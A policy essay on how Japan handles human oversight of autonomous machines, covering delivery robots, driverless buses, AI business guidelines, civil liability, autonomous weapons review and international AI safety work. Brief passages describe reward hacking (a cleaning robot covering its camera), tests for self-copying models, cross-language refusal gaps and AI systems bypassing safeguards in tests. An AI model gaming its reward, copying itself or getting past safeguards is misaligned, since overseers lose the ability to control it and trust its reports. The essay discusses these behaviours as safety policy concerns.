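The Second AI Basic Plan calls for people to take more responsibility, but does not clearly call for them to have more control over machines. The difference would matter to a company that runs 50 delivery robots with one operator. The robot strategy would encourage the company to reduce how often the operator has to step in, while the Second AI Basic Plan would call for a person to answer for the robots' decisions. If each robot decides once a minute whether to cross a road or wait, the operator has 1.2 seconds to consider each decision, too little time to really make any of them. The company could satisfy both documents by naming the operator as the responsible person, but that would be unfair if the operator had no real chance to prevent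 an accident. It would be more reasonable to hold the managers responsible, because they chose the robots, the routes and the number of operators, and had the time to think about those choices and the power to change them.

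## Rules that require human supervision of machines

Japan's rules for particular machines set minimum levels of human supervision, but its AI strategies set no general minimum. A driverless bus needs an appointed supervisor, a delivery robot needs an operator who can take control at any time, and a factory robot may need a fence. Software-only AI agents face little more than voluntary guidelines. The binding rules mostly cover machines that could hit and injure someone. Safety law in many countries follows this pattern, so Japanese attitudes to robots are not needed to explain it.

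### Driverless vehicles

At Level 3 of driving automation, the system drives under set conditions and a human driver takes over when it cannot continue. At Level 4, the system handles that situation itself by stopping the vehicle safely. Japan adapted its traffic law to Level 3 in 2019, according to a 2023 circular from the Kagoshima police. The country opened public roads to Level 4 on 1 April 2023, as Jiji Press reported in *自動運転「レベル4」解禁 自家用車は対象外* (2023). The new rules were meant for passenger services on fixed routes, mainly in depopulated areas, and did not cover private cars.

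An operator needs approval from two authorities to run a vehicle without a driver, according to a presentation by AIST researcher Kato (2023) that was checked with the transport ministry and the police. The regional transport bureau sets the conditions in which the vehicle's system may drive. The prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, then decides whether to permit the service.

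The permit covers only one driverless service. In its guide for applicants, the National Police Agency (2024) asks for the vehicle, the route, the days and hours, the people or goods on board, and the weather conditions for the service. A company permitted to carry visitors around a park on dry afternoons could not run the same bus across town in the snow under that permit.

The operator must also appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or watches from a control room, and on-site staff who can act on the supervisor's behalf. For remote supervision, Jiji Press listed equipment that shows the vehicle's position and transmits pictures and sound from inside and outside it. The supervisor does not steer or brake and is, in the Cabinet Office's terms, "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Under the Road Traffic Act, the supervisor must make sure the monitoring equipment is working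 and end the operation at once if it is not. After an accident, the supervisor must alert the emergency services, report to the police and send staff to the scene.

The town of Eiheiji planned to have one supervisor watch three seven-seat electric carts on a path for cyclists and pedestrians. In October 2023, a few months after the Level 4 service began, one of the carts touched an unoccupied bicycle beside the path. Nobody was hurt. The operator suspended the service and restarted it in March 2024, after engineers had made the cart better at recognising bicycles. A person watching three carts is unlikely to notice a badly placed bicycle in time to prevent such a collision, so the supervisor's job is mainly to limit the harm afterwards. The authorities and the operator treated even a minor contact as a reason to stop the service for months, which suggests that they take machines' mistakes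 seriously.

The transport ministry has since tried to speed up approvals. Its handbook for such services (2025) clarifies what reviewers examine and includes plans to publish past cases, so that later applicants know what to expect.

### Delivery robots on pavements

The same revision of the Road Traffic Act created a category called remotely operated small vehicles. These robots travel at up to 6 km/h and follow the rules for pedestrians, so they may use pavements. Operators do not need a permit, but they must notify the public safety commission. Each robot must have an emergency stop button and a mark identifying it as remotely operated.

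*JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み* (中坊 [Nakabo], 2026) explains that the law assumes a remote operator but lets the robot drive itself as long as the operator can take control at any time. The law is looser than the category's name, which suggests that a person steers the robot. Each robot also has to pass a conformity check. By May 2026, one person had operated up to four robots at once. The law thus leaves companies to work out how often operators should intervene.

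Nakabo, who leads work on robot safety at AIST, described a trial of two such robots near a railway station in Tokyo. The testers blocked the route with a traffic cone. AIST's robot drove around it unaided, while Panasonic's robot stopped and alerted its remote operator, who steered it around the cone. Nakabo reported no particular difference between the two and said neither felt wrong. A passer-by probably could not have told which robot a person was steering.

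A cone is an easy case because the robot can detect the obstacle. The testers also planned scenes in which it is unclear whether anyone should intervene. In one, several people partly block the path, leaving a gap that may be too narrow for the robot. In another, somebody walks slowly ahead, and the robot's safety margin shrinks so gradually that both the robot and the operator may miss the change. An alarm that sounds only when a collision is imminent would come too late for the operator to do much. The testers therefore wanted to know whether the system warns the operator when the robot's certainty or safety margin falls, and whether the operator gets enough information to decide what to do.

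The Cabinet Secretariat has complained that mandatory remote control limits how much labour patrol robots can save. One reason Nakabo gave for keeping a person involved is that AI, unlike people, cannot take responsibility. Makers also cannot control everything that an AI-driven robot does. If responsibility is the main reason for the rule, better software alone will not remove the need for an operator.

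### Fences, motors and collaborative robots

Japan's factory rules rely less on human supervision. Under the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health, if contact with an industrial robot could injure a worker, the employer must put up a fence or enclosure, or take other measures to prevent the danger. This duty applies whether the robot repeats a taught sequence or chooses its own motions.

Workers sometimes have to go inside the fence, for example to teach the robot a new task while it has power. The employer must then write procedures for the work and make sure that the worker or a watching colleague can stop the robot immediately. Workers who teach or inspect robots also need special training. The ordinance requires such close human control only while somebody is within reach of the arm.

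The ordinance's definition of an industrial robot excludes machines whose strongest drive motor has a rated output of 80 watts or less. The limit applies to each motor separately, so a robot arm with six 80-watt motors falls outside the definition. Robots with stronger motors can also work without a fence, so the limit is not a cap on the power of collaborative robots, though people sometimes describe it as one. In 2013 the labour ministry clarified that employers may use stronger robots this way if a risk assessment finds no danger to workers, or if the robot and its installation meet ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots.

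This was a real relaxation of the rules, long before the current enthusiasm for AI. It replaced a physical barrier with an employer's judgement about risk. Members of the economy ministry's robotics committee now find it hard to make the same judgement about AI robots.

### AI agents and the business guidelines

Software that acts by itself has no equivalent of the fence or the appointed supervisor. The law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026) warned companies against doing nothing just because the AI Promotion Act has no penalties, since official guidelines fill the gap. The most detailed are the *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2*, which the communications and economy ministries (MIC and METI) published on 31 March 2026.

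In *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）のポイント*, 簑田 (Minoda, 2026) considered the new material on AI agents and physical AI one of the most important changes in version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business. The ministries' examples include an airline's agent that suggests a destination, checks for seats and books the flight, and a warehouse robot that plans its own route.

The ministries ask for two main safeguards. One is a mechanism that brings human judgement into the process. The other is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access it needs. For example, an agent that compares flights needs to see prices but does not need the customer's credit card. Without the card, it cannot spend the customer's money by mistake. Least privilege complements supervision because it works even when nobody is watching.

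According to Minoda, these safeguards appear in the annex for developers, who build AI systems. The guidelines also cover providers, who build AI into products and services, and businesses that use AI. The principles common to all three groups include human judgement, but under the heading of fairness. It is presumably there more to catch biased decisions, such as the unfair rejection of a job applicant, than to restrain a machine that acts alone. The checklist for all three groups also includes guarding against relying too much on AI.

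In a footnote to its annex, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）* (2026), the communications ministry concedes that as agents become more autonomous, people alone may be unable to keep up with fast interactions between AI systems. For example, two purchasing agents could exchange a hundred offers before a manager had read the first. The ministry expects further study of other approaches, such as having AI systems monitor one another. This is sensible, but an AI monitor could share the blind spots of the system it watches, especially if both use the same underlying model.

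None of this is compulsory. The two ministries' overview of the annex, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）概要* (2026), tells companies to adapt the worksheets to their own business and leave out items that do not apply.

#### The same rule in Europe

The European Union has turned a similar idea into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Breaking these rules can lead to large fines. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules.

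Japan is clearly more permissive than Europe about human supervision. A Japanese company that releases an agent with no human check is ignoring official advice, while a European company that did the same with a high-risk system would be breaking the law once the rule applied. But many agents and robots do not count as high-risk in Europe, and Japan's rules for driverless buses and delivery robots are binding. The United States also relies on a voluntary framework for managing AI risk at the federal level, so Japan's approach is not unusual enough to need a cultural explanation.

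### A safety guide for AI robots

The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), a government body set up in February 2024, evaluates AI and writes guidance but does not regulate. In July 2026 it published a guide to evaluating AI robots that move, talk or carry things among people. Japan AISI (2026), in *AIロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド*, drew its advice from trials of two uses:

- **A café carrier** takes spoken orders, collects the food or drink and brings it to the customer. It has to cope with children who run up to it, and must not make customers anxious when it talks to them.
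- **A remotely operated delivery robot** travels through test sites and public streets while one operator watches several of them. The main difficulties are delayed or lost connections, the operator's grasp of the situation, and the division of responsibility.

The café trial, in which a robot was supposed to deliver a drink to a meeting room, exposed problems that a test of the software alone would probably have missed. Evaluators identified several risks that would remain even if the robot's model took every order correctly: the robot could interrupt the wrong meeting, fail to get help with a door, hit something because its map no longer matched the building, or startle people and cause them to fall.

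Japan AISI divides the risks of AI robots into physical, psychological and social risks. Physical risks include collisions, falls and dropped objects. One of its examples is a robot in South Korea that killed a man after apparently mistaking him for a box. Psychological risks include stress from a robot that speaks aggressively, and loneliness in people who depend on a robot instead of friends and family. Social risks include surveillance through a robot's cameras, discrimination, hacking and job losses. The categories overlap, since a hacked robot can also cause a collision.

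The guide sets out nine criteria for evaluating a robot. The examples in the table are a small selection.

| Criterion | Example of what an evaluator checks |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | The robot slows down and stops as it gets close to a person |
| Operational reasonableness | It does not wait in front of an emergency exit |
| Stability | It does not tip over when it stops suddenly |
| Appropriate human intervention | People can step in, and the robot asks for help when unsure |
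| Privacy | It does not read out a customer's address in public |
| Explainability | It can show why it has stopped |
| Verifiability | Its records allow investigators to reconstruct an accident |
| Sound perception and judgement | It asks again when an instruction is unclear |
| Appropriate interaction | It does not lead people to trust it too much |

The last criterion conflicts slightly with the popular picture of friendly Japanese robots, because it implies that people can be too comfortable around robots. Japan AISI warns that a robot that seems too affectionate can make people overconfident or dependent. It also describes people who walk close to a robot because they assume it will always avoid them.

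#### Appropriate human intervention

This criterion requires that operators, staff or remote helpers be able to intervene when necessary, and that the robot be able to ask them for help when it is uncertain. Intervention can be less drastic than an emergency stop. For example, a robot whose path is blocked might pause, then ask the people nearby to move, and call a remote operator only if that fails.

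Japan AISI lists four ways in which intervention can go wrong:

1. People cannot work out how to intervene, or the means of doing so are too slow, and the robot's mistake becomes an accident.
2. The robot needs help so often that people start to respond as a formality, without really judging the situation.
3. An attacker gains the authority to control the robot remotely and uses it to hurt somebody.
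4. The conditions for returning to autonomous operation are wrong or unclear, so the robot sets off again while the danger remains.

Evaluators should check that the company has defined when people intervene, for instance when the robot stops, moves slowly or switches to remote control. The company should also have named the people allowed to intervene, verified their identity, and kept a record, for a set period, of who did what and when. Evaluators should also test exceptional cases. For example, if nobody answers the door and the robot may be at the wrong house, it should contact the operator or check the address again.

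The second danger on the list matters most to the argument about autonomy because it means more human involvement is not always safer. If an operator receives 200 requests a day to approve a road crossing, and 199 of the crossings are safe, the operator will probably start approving them by habit and may approve the dangerous one too. A robot that asked only about the ten hardest crossings might get more careful answers, if it could identify them.

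Japan AISI's guide sets no maximum number of robots per operator and no time limit for an operator to respond. It leaves these limits to be set for each use, which is reasonable, since a robot carrying items in a café can wait longer for help than a robot in a road. But two companies could both follow the guide and provide very different amounts of supervision. Japan AISI also warns that following the guide does not guarantee that a robot is safe or legal.

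The guide also leaves some of the most autonomous robots to later editions: those that use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken instructions directly into movements. The current edition covers robots that use separate AI functions to understand language, recognise images and recognise speech. With separate functions, an evaluator can sometimes find out whether the robot misheard an order or failed to see a chair. This is harder when a single model does everything. Japan AISI expects the same types of risk to apply to robots that use these models, but it has not yet worked out how to evaluate them, even though they are the robots that the government most wants to develop.

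Robot makers including Kawasaki, Panasonic and Hitachi belong to the group that prepared the guide. They know the practical problems well, but they have an interest in criteria that their products can meet.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

Voluntary guidelines can still matter in court. If a company injures somebody, a judge may ask whether it took reasonable care, and official guidance is one indication of what that involves. The economy ministry therefore set up a study group on how existing civil liability law applies to AI. *Japanese policy and regulatory developments* (Ishikawa, Hattori and Yamazaki, 2026) described the group's draft report from January. The ministry has since published the final guidance, as Shirane and Yasuda (2026) explained in a newsletter for the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune.

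The draft distinguished between AI that supports a human decision and AI that replaces one. With decision-support AI, a person makes the final decision and must take the same care as they would without it. A doctor who uses software to read a scan cannot blame the software for a careless diagnosis. Developers and providers may have to explain what the system can do and where it fails.

Users of decision-making AI are expected to rely on its output, so it would make little sense to blame them for not checking every result. Their duty is instead to set up and run technical and organisational measures that keep the whole system under control. Developers and providers must take reasonably feasible design measures to make the AI safe. The study group thought that most AI systems were decision-support systems. The final guidance's examples of decision-making AI include AI that inspects products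 for visible defects.

The study group preferred to look at how a company uses an AI agent rather than have special liability rules for agents. A company that lets an agent handle customer complaints, for example, should plan for foreseeable problems, ensure a person can intervene when the agent makes a mistake, and keep monitoring and improving the system.

The threat of having to pay damages gives companies a reason to supervise AI even where no regulator requires it. However, this threat works only if victims can prove what went wrong, and many small losses will never reach a court. It is also a weak deterrent against a disaster so large that the company could not pay for it.

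### A lost connection beside a child

A delivery robot is moving along a pavement at 6 km/h when a six-year-old comes up to look at it. At that moment the robot loses its connection to the remote operator, who is also watching three other robots.

At this speed the robot covers about 1.7 metres a second. If its software waits two seconds before treating the connection as lost, the robot travels 3.3 metres with nobody able to take control. It therefore has to detect the child and stop by itself. The law lets it drive itself only while the operator can take over, so it has no clear legal basis for continuing its journey.

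| When | Who | What they should do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | The delivery company | Make sure the robot passes the conformity check, notify the commission, fit the mark and stop button, and provide an operator | Law |
| Before the trip | The developer | Design the robot to stop or withdraw safely if it loses its connection | Guidance, and probably the duty of care |
| When the connection fails | The remote operator | Notice the alert, try to reconnect and send someone to the robot's last known position | Guidance and company procedures |
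| At the scene | Company staff | Check on the child and move the robot if it is in the way | Company procedures |
| Before restarting | The operator or staff | Confirm that the child is clear, and record what happened | Guidance |

The child's parent may press the emergency stop button but should not have to. The robot should also signal that it has stopped because it lost its connection. Otherwise a passer-by might push it out of the way just as the connection returns and it sets off again.

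Stopping is not always the safest response, because a robot that stops suddenly halfway across a road is left in traffic, and the child may follow it there. Japan AISI mentions both a safe stop and an autonomous withdrawal, but the company has to decide in advance which one suits each part of the route. The operator cannot decide during the failure without being able to see the child.

Suppose the robot does hit the child. If it kept moving because of a fault in the software that detects a lost connection, the developer may be liable. If the company knew that the connection often failed on that street and sent the robot there anyway, the company is more clearly at fault. If the connection came back and the operator restarted the robot without looking at the camera, the operator was careless, and the company would normally be liable for its employee's carelessness. The robot's records would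 help distinguish these cases if it kept recording while offline.

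## Autonomous weapons and human control

A government can let shops decide how closely to supervise their robots, but it can't easily avoid taking a position on autonomous weapons, because other governments ask for one and its armed forces need to know what they may build. Japan has said it will not develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement. However, it does want weapons with some autonomy, and in 2024 it argued that international rules on them need not be legally binding.

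### What Japan refuses to build

Japan held this position before the current AI boom. In March 2019, its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament said that the country had not developed fully autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so, according to *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019). The ambassador also mentioned "positive effects" of autonomous weapons under human oversight.

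Japan gave a much fuller account in May 2024, in *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The paper concerns weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without an operator intervening further. The ministry wanted to rule out only two kinds of weapon: those that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law (the law of war, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets), and lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. It wanted limits on other autonomous weapons, such as on the types of target they may attack and on where and how long they operate.

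Suppose a commander sends an armed drone boat to a stretch of sea for two hours, with orders to attack only a certain type of warship. The boat finds and attacks a ship without further human approval. It fits Japan's description of an autonomous weapon, but a person chose the type of target, the place and the time. Japan's paper seems to permit the boat if those choices amount to "an appropriate level of human judgment". Nobody would have to approve the attack (be "in the loop"), or perhaps even supervise the boat and be able to stop it (be "on the loop").

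The Foreign Ministry did not want to define forbidden weapons by their degree of autonomy alone, because autonomy is a spectrum and the technology keeps changing. It also worried that rules aimed at autonomous technology, rather than at weapons, could discourage civilian innovation.

### What human involvement means

In the same paper, the Foreign Ministry wrote that commanders and operators need enough information about a weapon to exercise appropriate judgement, and must use it within a responsible chain of human command. It noted that countries disagree about terms such as "human control" and "human supervision", and that the human involvement needed depends on the weapon's characteristics and on future technology. Japan has therefore not committed to any specific minimum, such as requiring a person to approve every target.

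The ministry gave several reasons for requiring human involvement. One is that fully autonomous lethal weapons do not yet reliably comply with the law. This reason would no longer hold if machines became better than soldiers at recognising civilians. Another is accountability, since the law of war binds people, not machines, and it may be hard to establish who is responsible for an attack that no person was involved in. As with delivery robots, better machines would not solve this problem, though a commander could be accountable for a weapon without supervising it.

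The ministry also wanted people to be able to prevent or correct malfunctions and "out-of-control behavior". It was thinking of weapons that attack the wrong target, not an AI that takes over the world. Still, Japanese officials evidently worry about losing control of armed machines.

Like Japan, Britain and France oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025). Japan took its description of autonomous weapons from a 2023 proposal it made with Australia, Canada, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Despite Japan's reputation for loving robots, its official position is not noticeably more permissive than that of its partners.

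### A binding treaty

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty to which its 128 members can add a protocol for each kind of weapon. In its 2024 paper, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that the outcome needed "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules". It thought that rules would be effective only if countries adopted them by consensus and those with advanced technology took part. It also thought that codes of conduct, guidelines and political declarations could help.

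Japan (2025) again called for effective rules in a November 2025 statement to the convention's members, but left out the remark about legal force. It stressed the need to balance security and humanitarian concerns in an "extremely severe security environment".

Japan's recent votes at the United Nations are less clear. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, but the official summary, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), gives only the totals. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution urging the convention's members to begin negotiating an instrument on these weapons. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the opponents were the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel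 and Belarus. Japan therefore did not vote against the draft with its ally the United States, though it may have abstained. Even a vote in favour would not commit Japan to a treaty, because an instrument need not be legally binding.

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), while the United States proposed a non-binding text. The members compromised by asking a group of government experts to write a text by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. 日本時事新聞 found no remarks by Japan in the conference's published documents, so Japan's last known statement on whether rules should be legally binding is two and a half years old.

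The experts will start from the elements they agreed on in September 2026. These include responsible human command, a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible, and limits on targets, duration and area. Japan asked for much the same in 2024. More than 70 countries consider the experts' work a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

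日本時事新聞 defended Japan's caution about a treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that if North Korea, Russia and China stayed out, the treaty would restrict Japan but not its neighbours. This is a serious argument, but Japan has accepted that kind of imbalance before. It belongs to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined, and was presiding over its members' meeting in November 2025. Japan may be more cautious this time because it expects autonomous weapons to matter more to its defence than mines do.

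### How the Defence Ministry reviews its projects

In June 2025, the Defence Ministry issued a guideline that turned Japan's international position into a procedure for its own engineers. In *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025), Nakatani said the guideline was meant to manage risk in research and development and to let companies know what to expect, which should encourage the use of AI in equipment. He linked the ministry's interest in AI to new ways of fighting and a rapidly declining population.

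The review has up to three stages:

1. **Sorting by risk.** Officials ask whether the AI's output affects any function that can destroy something. If it does not, the system is low-risk, and the office running the project assesses it without a separate review.
2. **Legal and policy review.** Every other project goes to a meeting that includes legal experts, before work begins. They check that the planned weapon could comply with international and Japanese law, and that it is not a lethal weapon operating completely without human involvement. The ministry cancels a project that fails.
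3. **Technical review.** A project that passes counts as high-risk. Specialists within the ministry then examine it before it starts, before design approval, before testing and before operation, and consult outside experts if necessary.

The technical review covers seven requirements. For example, operators must be able to intervene at the right time and to the right degree, and designers must guard against excessive reliance on the AI. The ministry also wants enough documentation to check later how a company built and trained the system.

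The table applies the procedure to an imaginary unmanned ground vehicle.

| What the AI does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Steers an unarmed vehicle that carries supplies | Low-risk; the project office assesses it |
| Finds enemy vehicles and aims a gun, but an operator decides whether to fire | Legal and policy review, then technical review if it passes |
| Attacks a type of vehicle, in an area and period that a commander chose, without asking again | Depends on whether the reviewers think the commander's choices involve enough human judgement |
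| Chooses and attacks people with nobody able to direct or stop it | Cancellation |

The guideline does not settle the third case, which is the difficult one. Reviewers must ask whether the design allows "an appropriate level of human judgment" to intervene, but they have no numerical test for what is appropriate. The ministry also described its ban on weapons without human involvement as current policy, which it may revise if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan accepts.

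This procedure is stricter than Japan's voluntary guidelines for businesses because the ministry can stop its own projects. But the ministry also wants the weapons it reviews. The Japan Times pointed out that objectivity is a challenge because the ministry's own officials do the screening, and that the results depend on how much companies disclose about their AI. An independent reviewer would have less reason to approve a doubtful project, but would need access to military secrets.

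The guideline also has gaps. It applies to research and development, so it does not govern how troops use a finished weapon, and a drone bought ready-made from abroad would apparently not go through the same review. Because it defines AI as machine-learning software, a weapon that selected targets using hand-coded rules could fall outside it, although the law of war would still apply. The ministry decides case by case how to handle projects that were already under way in June 2025.

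### Plans for more autonomy

Defence and policing are among the 18 fields in the government's AI Robotics Strategy, but the Cabinet Secretariat's roadmaps for these two fields do not include weapons. Defence robots would patrol bases, handle supplies and search for people after major earthquakes, and later do dangerous work such as decontamination. The police would use robots for patrols and rescue, and later for bomb disposal and managing crowds. The main reason given for the defence robots is that the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's armed forces, expect to have fewer members as the population shrinks.

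The separation from weapons is only partial. The same roadmap favours dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and expresses hope that success in civilian markets will improve the quality and quantity of defence equipment. A navigation system developed for a warehouse robot could end up in an armed vehicle.

Plans by Japan's Ministry of Defense include combat. The Decoder reported that the ministry's first AI policy, in July 2024, prioritized target detection and unmanned systems. The Japan Times expected the 2025 guideline to cover drones and unmanned ships that support combat. An illustration in the ministry's summary of the guideline (Ministry of Defense, 2025) includes destroying enemy unmanned ground vehicles, as well as carrying supplies and patients.

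Japan's alliance with the United States adds pressure to go further. In September 2026 the Defence Ministry published its analysis of the US-Israeli conflict with Iran, in which American forces used AI to select targets and means of attack. Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) reported the ministry's conclusion that the SDF must keep pace with American decision-making. An official warned that the two countries would otherwise find it difficult to work together. The ministry wants to make maximum use of AI while keeping people involved, and the government plans to reflect the analysis in its main security documents by the end of the year.

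Speed and human involvement are hard to combine. If an AI proposes 100 targets an hour for one officer to approve, the officer has 36 seconds for each. That may be enough to confirm a ship is a warship, but probably not to find out who is inside a building. The officer remains in the loop and accountable even though the AI has done most of the judging.

Rules on autonomous weapons may not cover this case, because a person orders each attack. In 2024 Japan asked for such rules to be kept separate from the wider debate on military AI, which includes tools that help commanders decide. In April 2025 it sent the UN another paper on that debate, *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on Artificial Intelligence* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The government's Second AI Basic Plan promises to balance humanitarian and security concerns in discussions of military AI, but the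 Cabinet Office did not explain how. The plan also calls for defence that makes maximum use of data and AI.

### What the public thinks

In 2019 and 2021, Ipsos surveyed people in Japan and other countries about autonomous weapons. A limited search found neither the Japanese results nor any newer poll of the Japanese public on the subject. It is therefore unclear whether people in Japan are now more or less willing than others to let a machine decide whom to kill.

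In the survey that led to the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, Japanese respondents who wanted to forbid humanoids from doing something often named activities such as crime and war. This is limited evidence of attitudes to autonomous weapons, because the answers date from 2011 or earlier and concerned humanoids rather than drones or missiles.

Objecting to robots in war is also different from objecting to their autonomy. Japan's constitution renounces war, and a pacifist may dislike a remote-controlled drone as much as one that picks its own targets. Pollsters could separate the two objections with the split design suggested for delivery robots, telling only half the respondents that an operator approves each attack.

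## Japan's part in international AI safety work, and whether attitudes explain it

In the talks on autonomous weapons, Japan favored rules that many countries would accept over legally binding ones. It has taken the same approach to civilian AI. Its international work in that area began in 2016 with a list of principles that included keeping AI under human control. This early start counts against the idea that comfort with robots has kept Japan from speaking up about autonomous machines.

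### Controllability in 2016

In April 2016 the G7's ministers for information and communications met in Takamatsu, Japan. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister and now its prime minister, chaired the meeting. She proposed that the G7 start work on common principles for developing AI, and offered eight to begin with. One was controllability, meaning that people should be able to control AI systems. The others included transparency, safety, security and accountability.

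A panel at Takaichi's ministry published a fuller draft in July 2017. It encouraged developers to test a system in a closed environment, such as a laboratory, before releasing it, and to check whether people or other trustworthy AI systems could monitor it, disconnect it from the network and shut it down. One danger the panel considered was reward hacking, in which a system achieves its stated goal without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. AI safety researchers still worry about this. The panel wanted the principles to be non-binding.

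Japan chaired the G20 in 2019. That June the group, which includes China, India and Russia, adopted AI principles taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Under the principles, AI should be safe throughout its lifecycle and have safeguards that leave room for human decisions. The principles are voluntary, which probably made it easier for the United States, China and Russia all to accept them.

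In its white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party gives Japan much of the credit for this history. It wrote that the OECD's principles were based on Japan's 2016 proposal, Japan's own 2019 principles and an idea about data flows that Japan put to the G20 summit in Osaka. The party has an interest in making Japan look influential. The OECD adopted its original principles a month before the Osaka summit, so the summit could not have influenced them, though the 2016 proposal could have.

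Officials and experts wrote the 2016 and 2017 principles, so the principles are not evidence that the Japanese public feared losing control of AI. They do show that any ease with robots in Japan did not stop the government from raising the subject years before chatbots made it widely discussed.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and by October the G7 had agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's 11 actions include testing models for dangers before and after release, publishing what they can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting models from theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The dangers to test for include models that help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, copy themselves, or train other models. Japan's best-known diplomatic project on AI therefore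 covered loss of control, but only as one of many concerns.

In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code. Participating developers answer a questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, secure their systems, handle incidents, label AI-generated content and fund safety research. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit or score them.

At the launch, thirteen companies pledged to take part. Seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and six were American, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The scheme thus attracted several of the most important developers, but none from China, and more than half of the first volunteers came from Japan, which builds few of the most capable models. By September 2025 the OECD had 20 reports to analyse.

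If a developer reports that it tests every model for the ability to copy itself, then skips the test to meet a deadline, no authority can fine it under the code. A journalist or former employee could compare the report with what happened, and customers might care, but a company with poor practices can avoid that risk by not reporting. The scheme is probably most useful for giving careful companies a common format and showing others what those companies do.

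Japan has also used the Process to win support from other countries. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members support the Process's aims, began in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. In its white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party announced a second in-person meeting for 2026, intended to bring in more developing countries. Membership requires little of a government, so the group's size is better evidence of goodwill towards Japan than of any change in how companies build AI.

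### Japan AISI's work abroad

Japan AISI was a founding member of a network of government AI safety bodies that first met in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". They run joint exercises in which several countries test the same models and compare methods. One exercise tested how well evaluation methods work in different languages, which matters to Japan because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in Japanese.

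The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the rest of the institute's international work. The institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, sent people to Singapore's exercises in attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, and helped hold a forum on trustworthy AI in January 2026. It has also released a free tool for testing AI systems, partly to show foreign institutes concretely what Japan means by safety.

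Japan's AI Safety Institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time, compared with about 60 at its American counterpart, CAISI, and about 200 at Britain's institute. The first AI Basic Plan, of December 2025, called for roughly doubling the number immediately. Prime Minister Takaichi plans to bring it to about the size of the British institute, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Post Election Japan*.

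The Japan AI Safety Institute will find it difficult to increase its staff almost sevenfold. It reported a shortage of AI specialists and said that civil-service rules limit what it can offer them. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technical organisations are involved in the institute, and it complained that so many layers made it hard to respond quickly. The Liberal Democratic Party wants the government to pay high and flexible salaries and to use the British institute as its benchmark. If Japan has said less than Britain about the most dangerous abilities of AI, the sevenfold difference in staff is a simpler explanation than the influence of Shinto.

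### New ambitions since July 2026

The government's interest in frontier AI (the most capable models at any time) grew sharply in 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it could find many unknown weaknesses in major software. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported in June that the government had drafted a new AI plan with such models in mind, stressing cooperation with foreign agencies and developers.

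In the final version of the Second AI Basic Plan (July 2026), Japan's Cabinet Office promised to take the lead in international talks on governing frontier AI and to hold an AI summit in Japan "at an early date". It wants Japan AISI to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security and to exchange information with other countries about weaknesses and incidents. The government also plans to use frontier models to look for weaknesses in its most important systems.

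In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies went further, calling for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cited recent cases of AI systems bypassing safeguards in tests.

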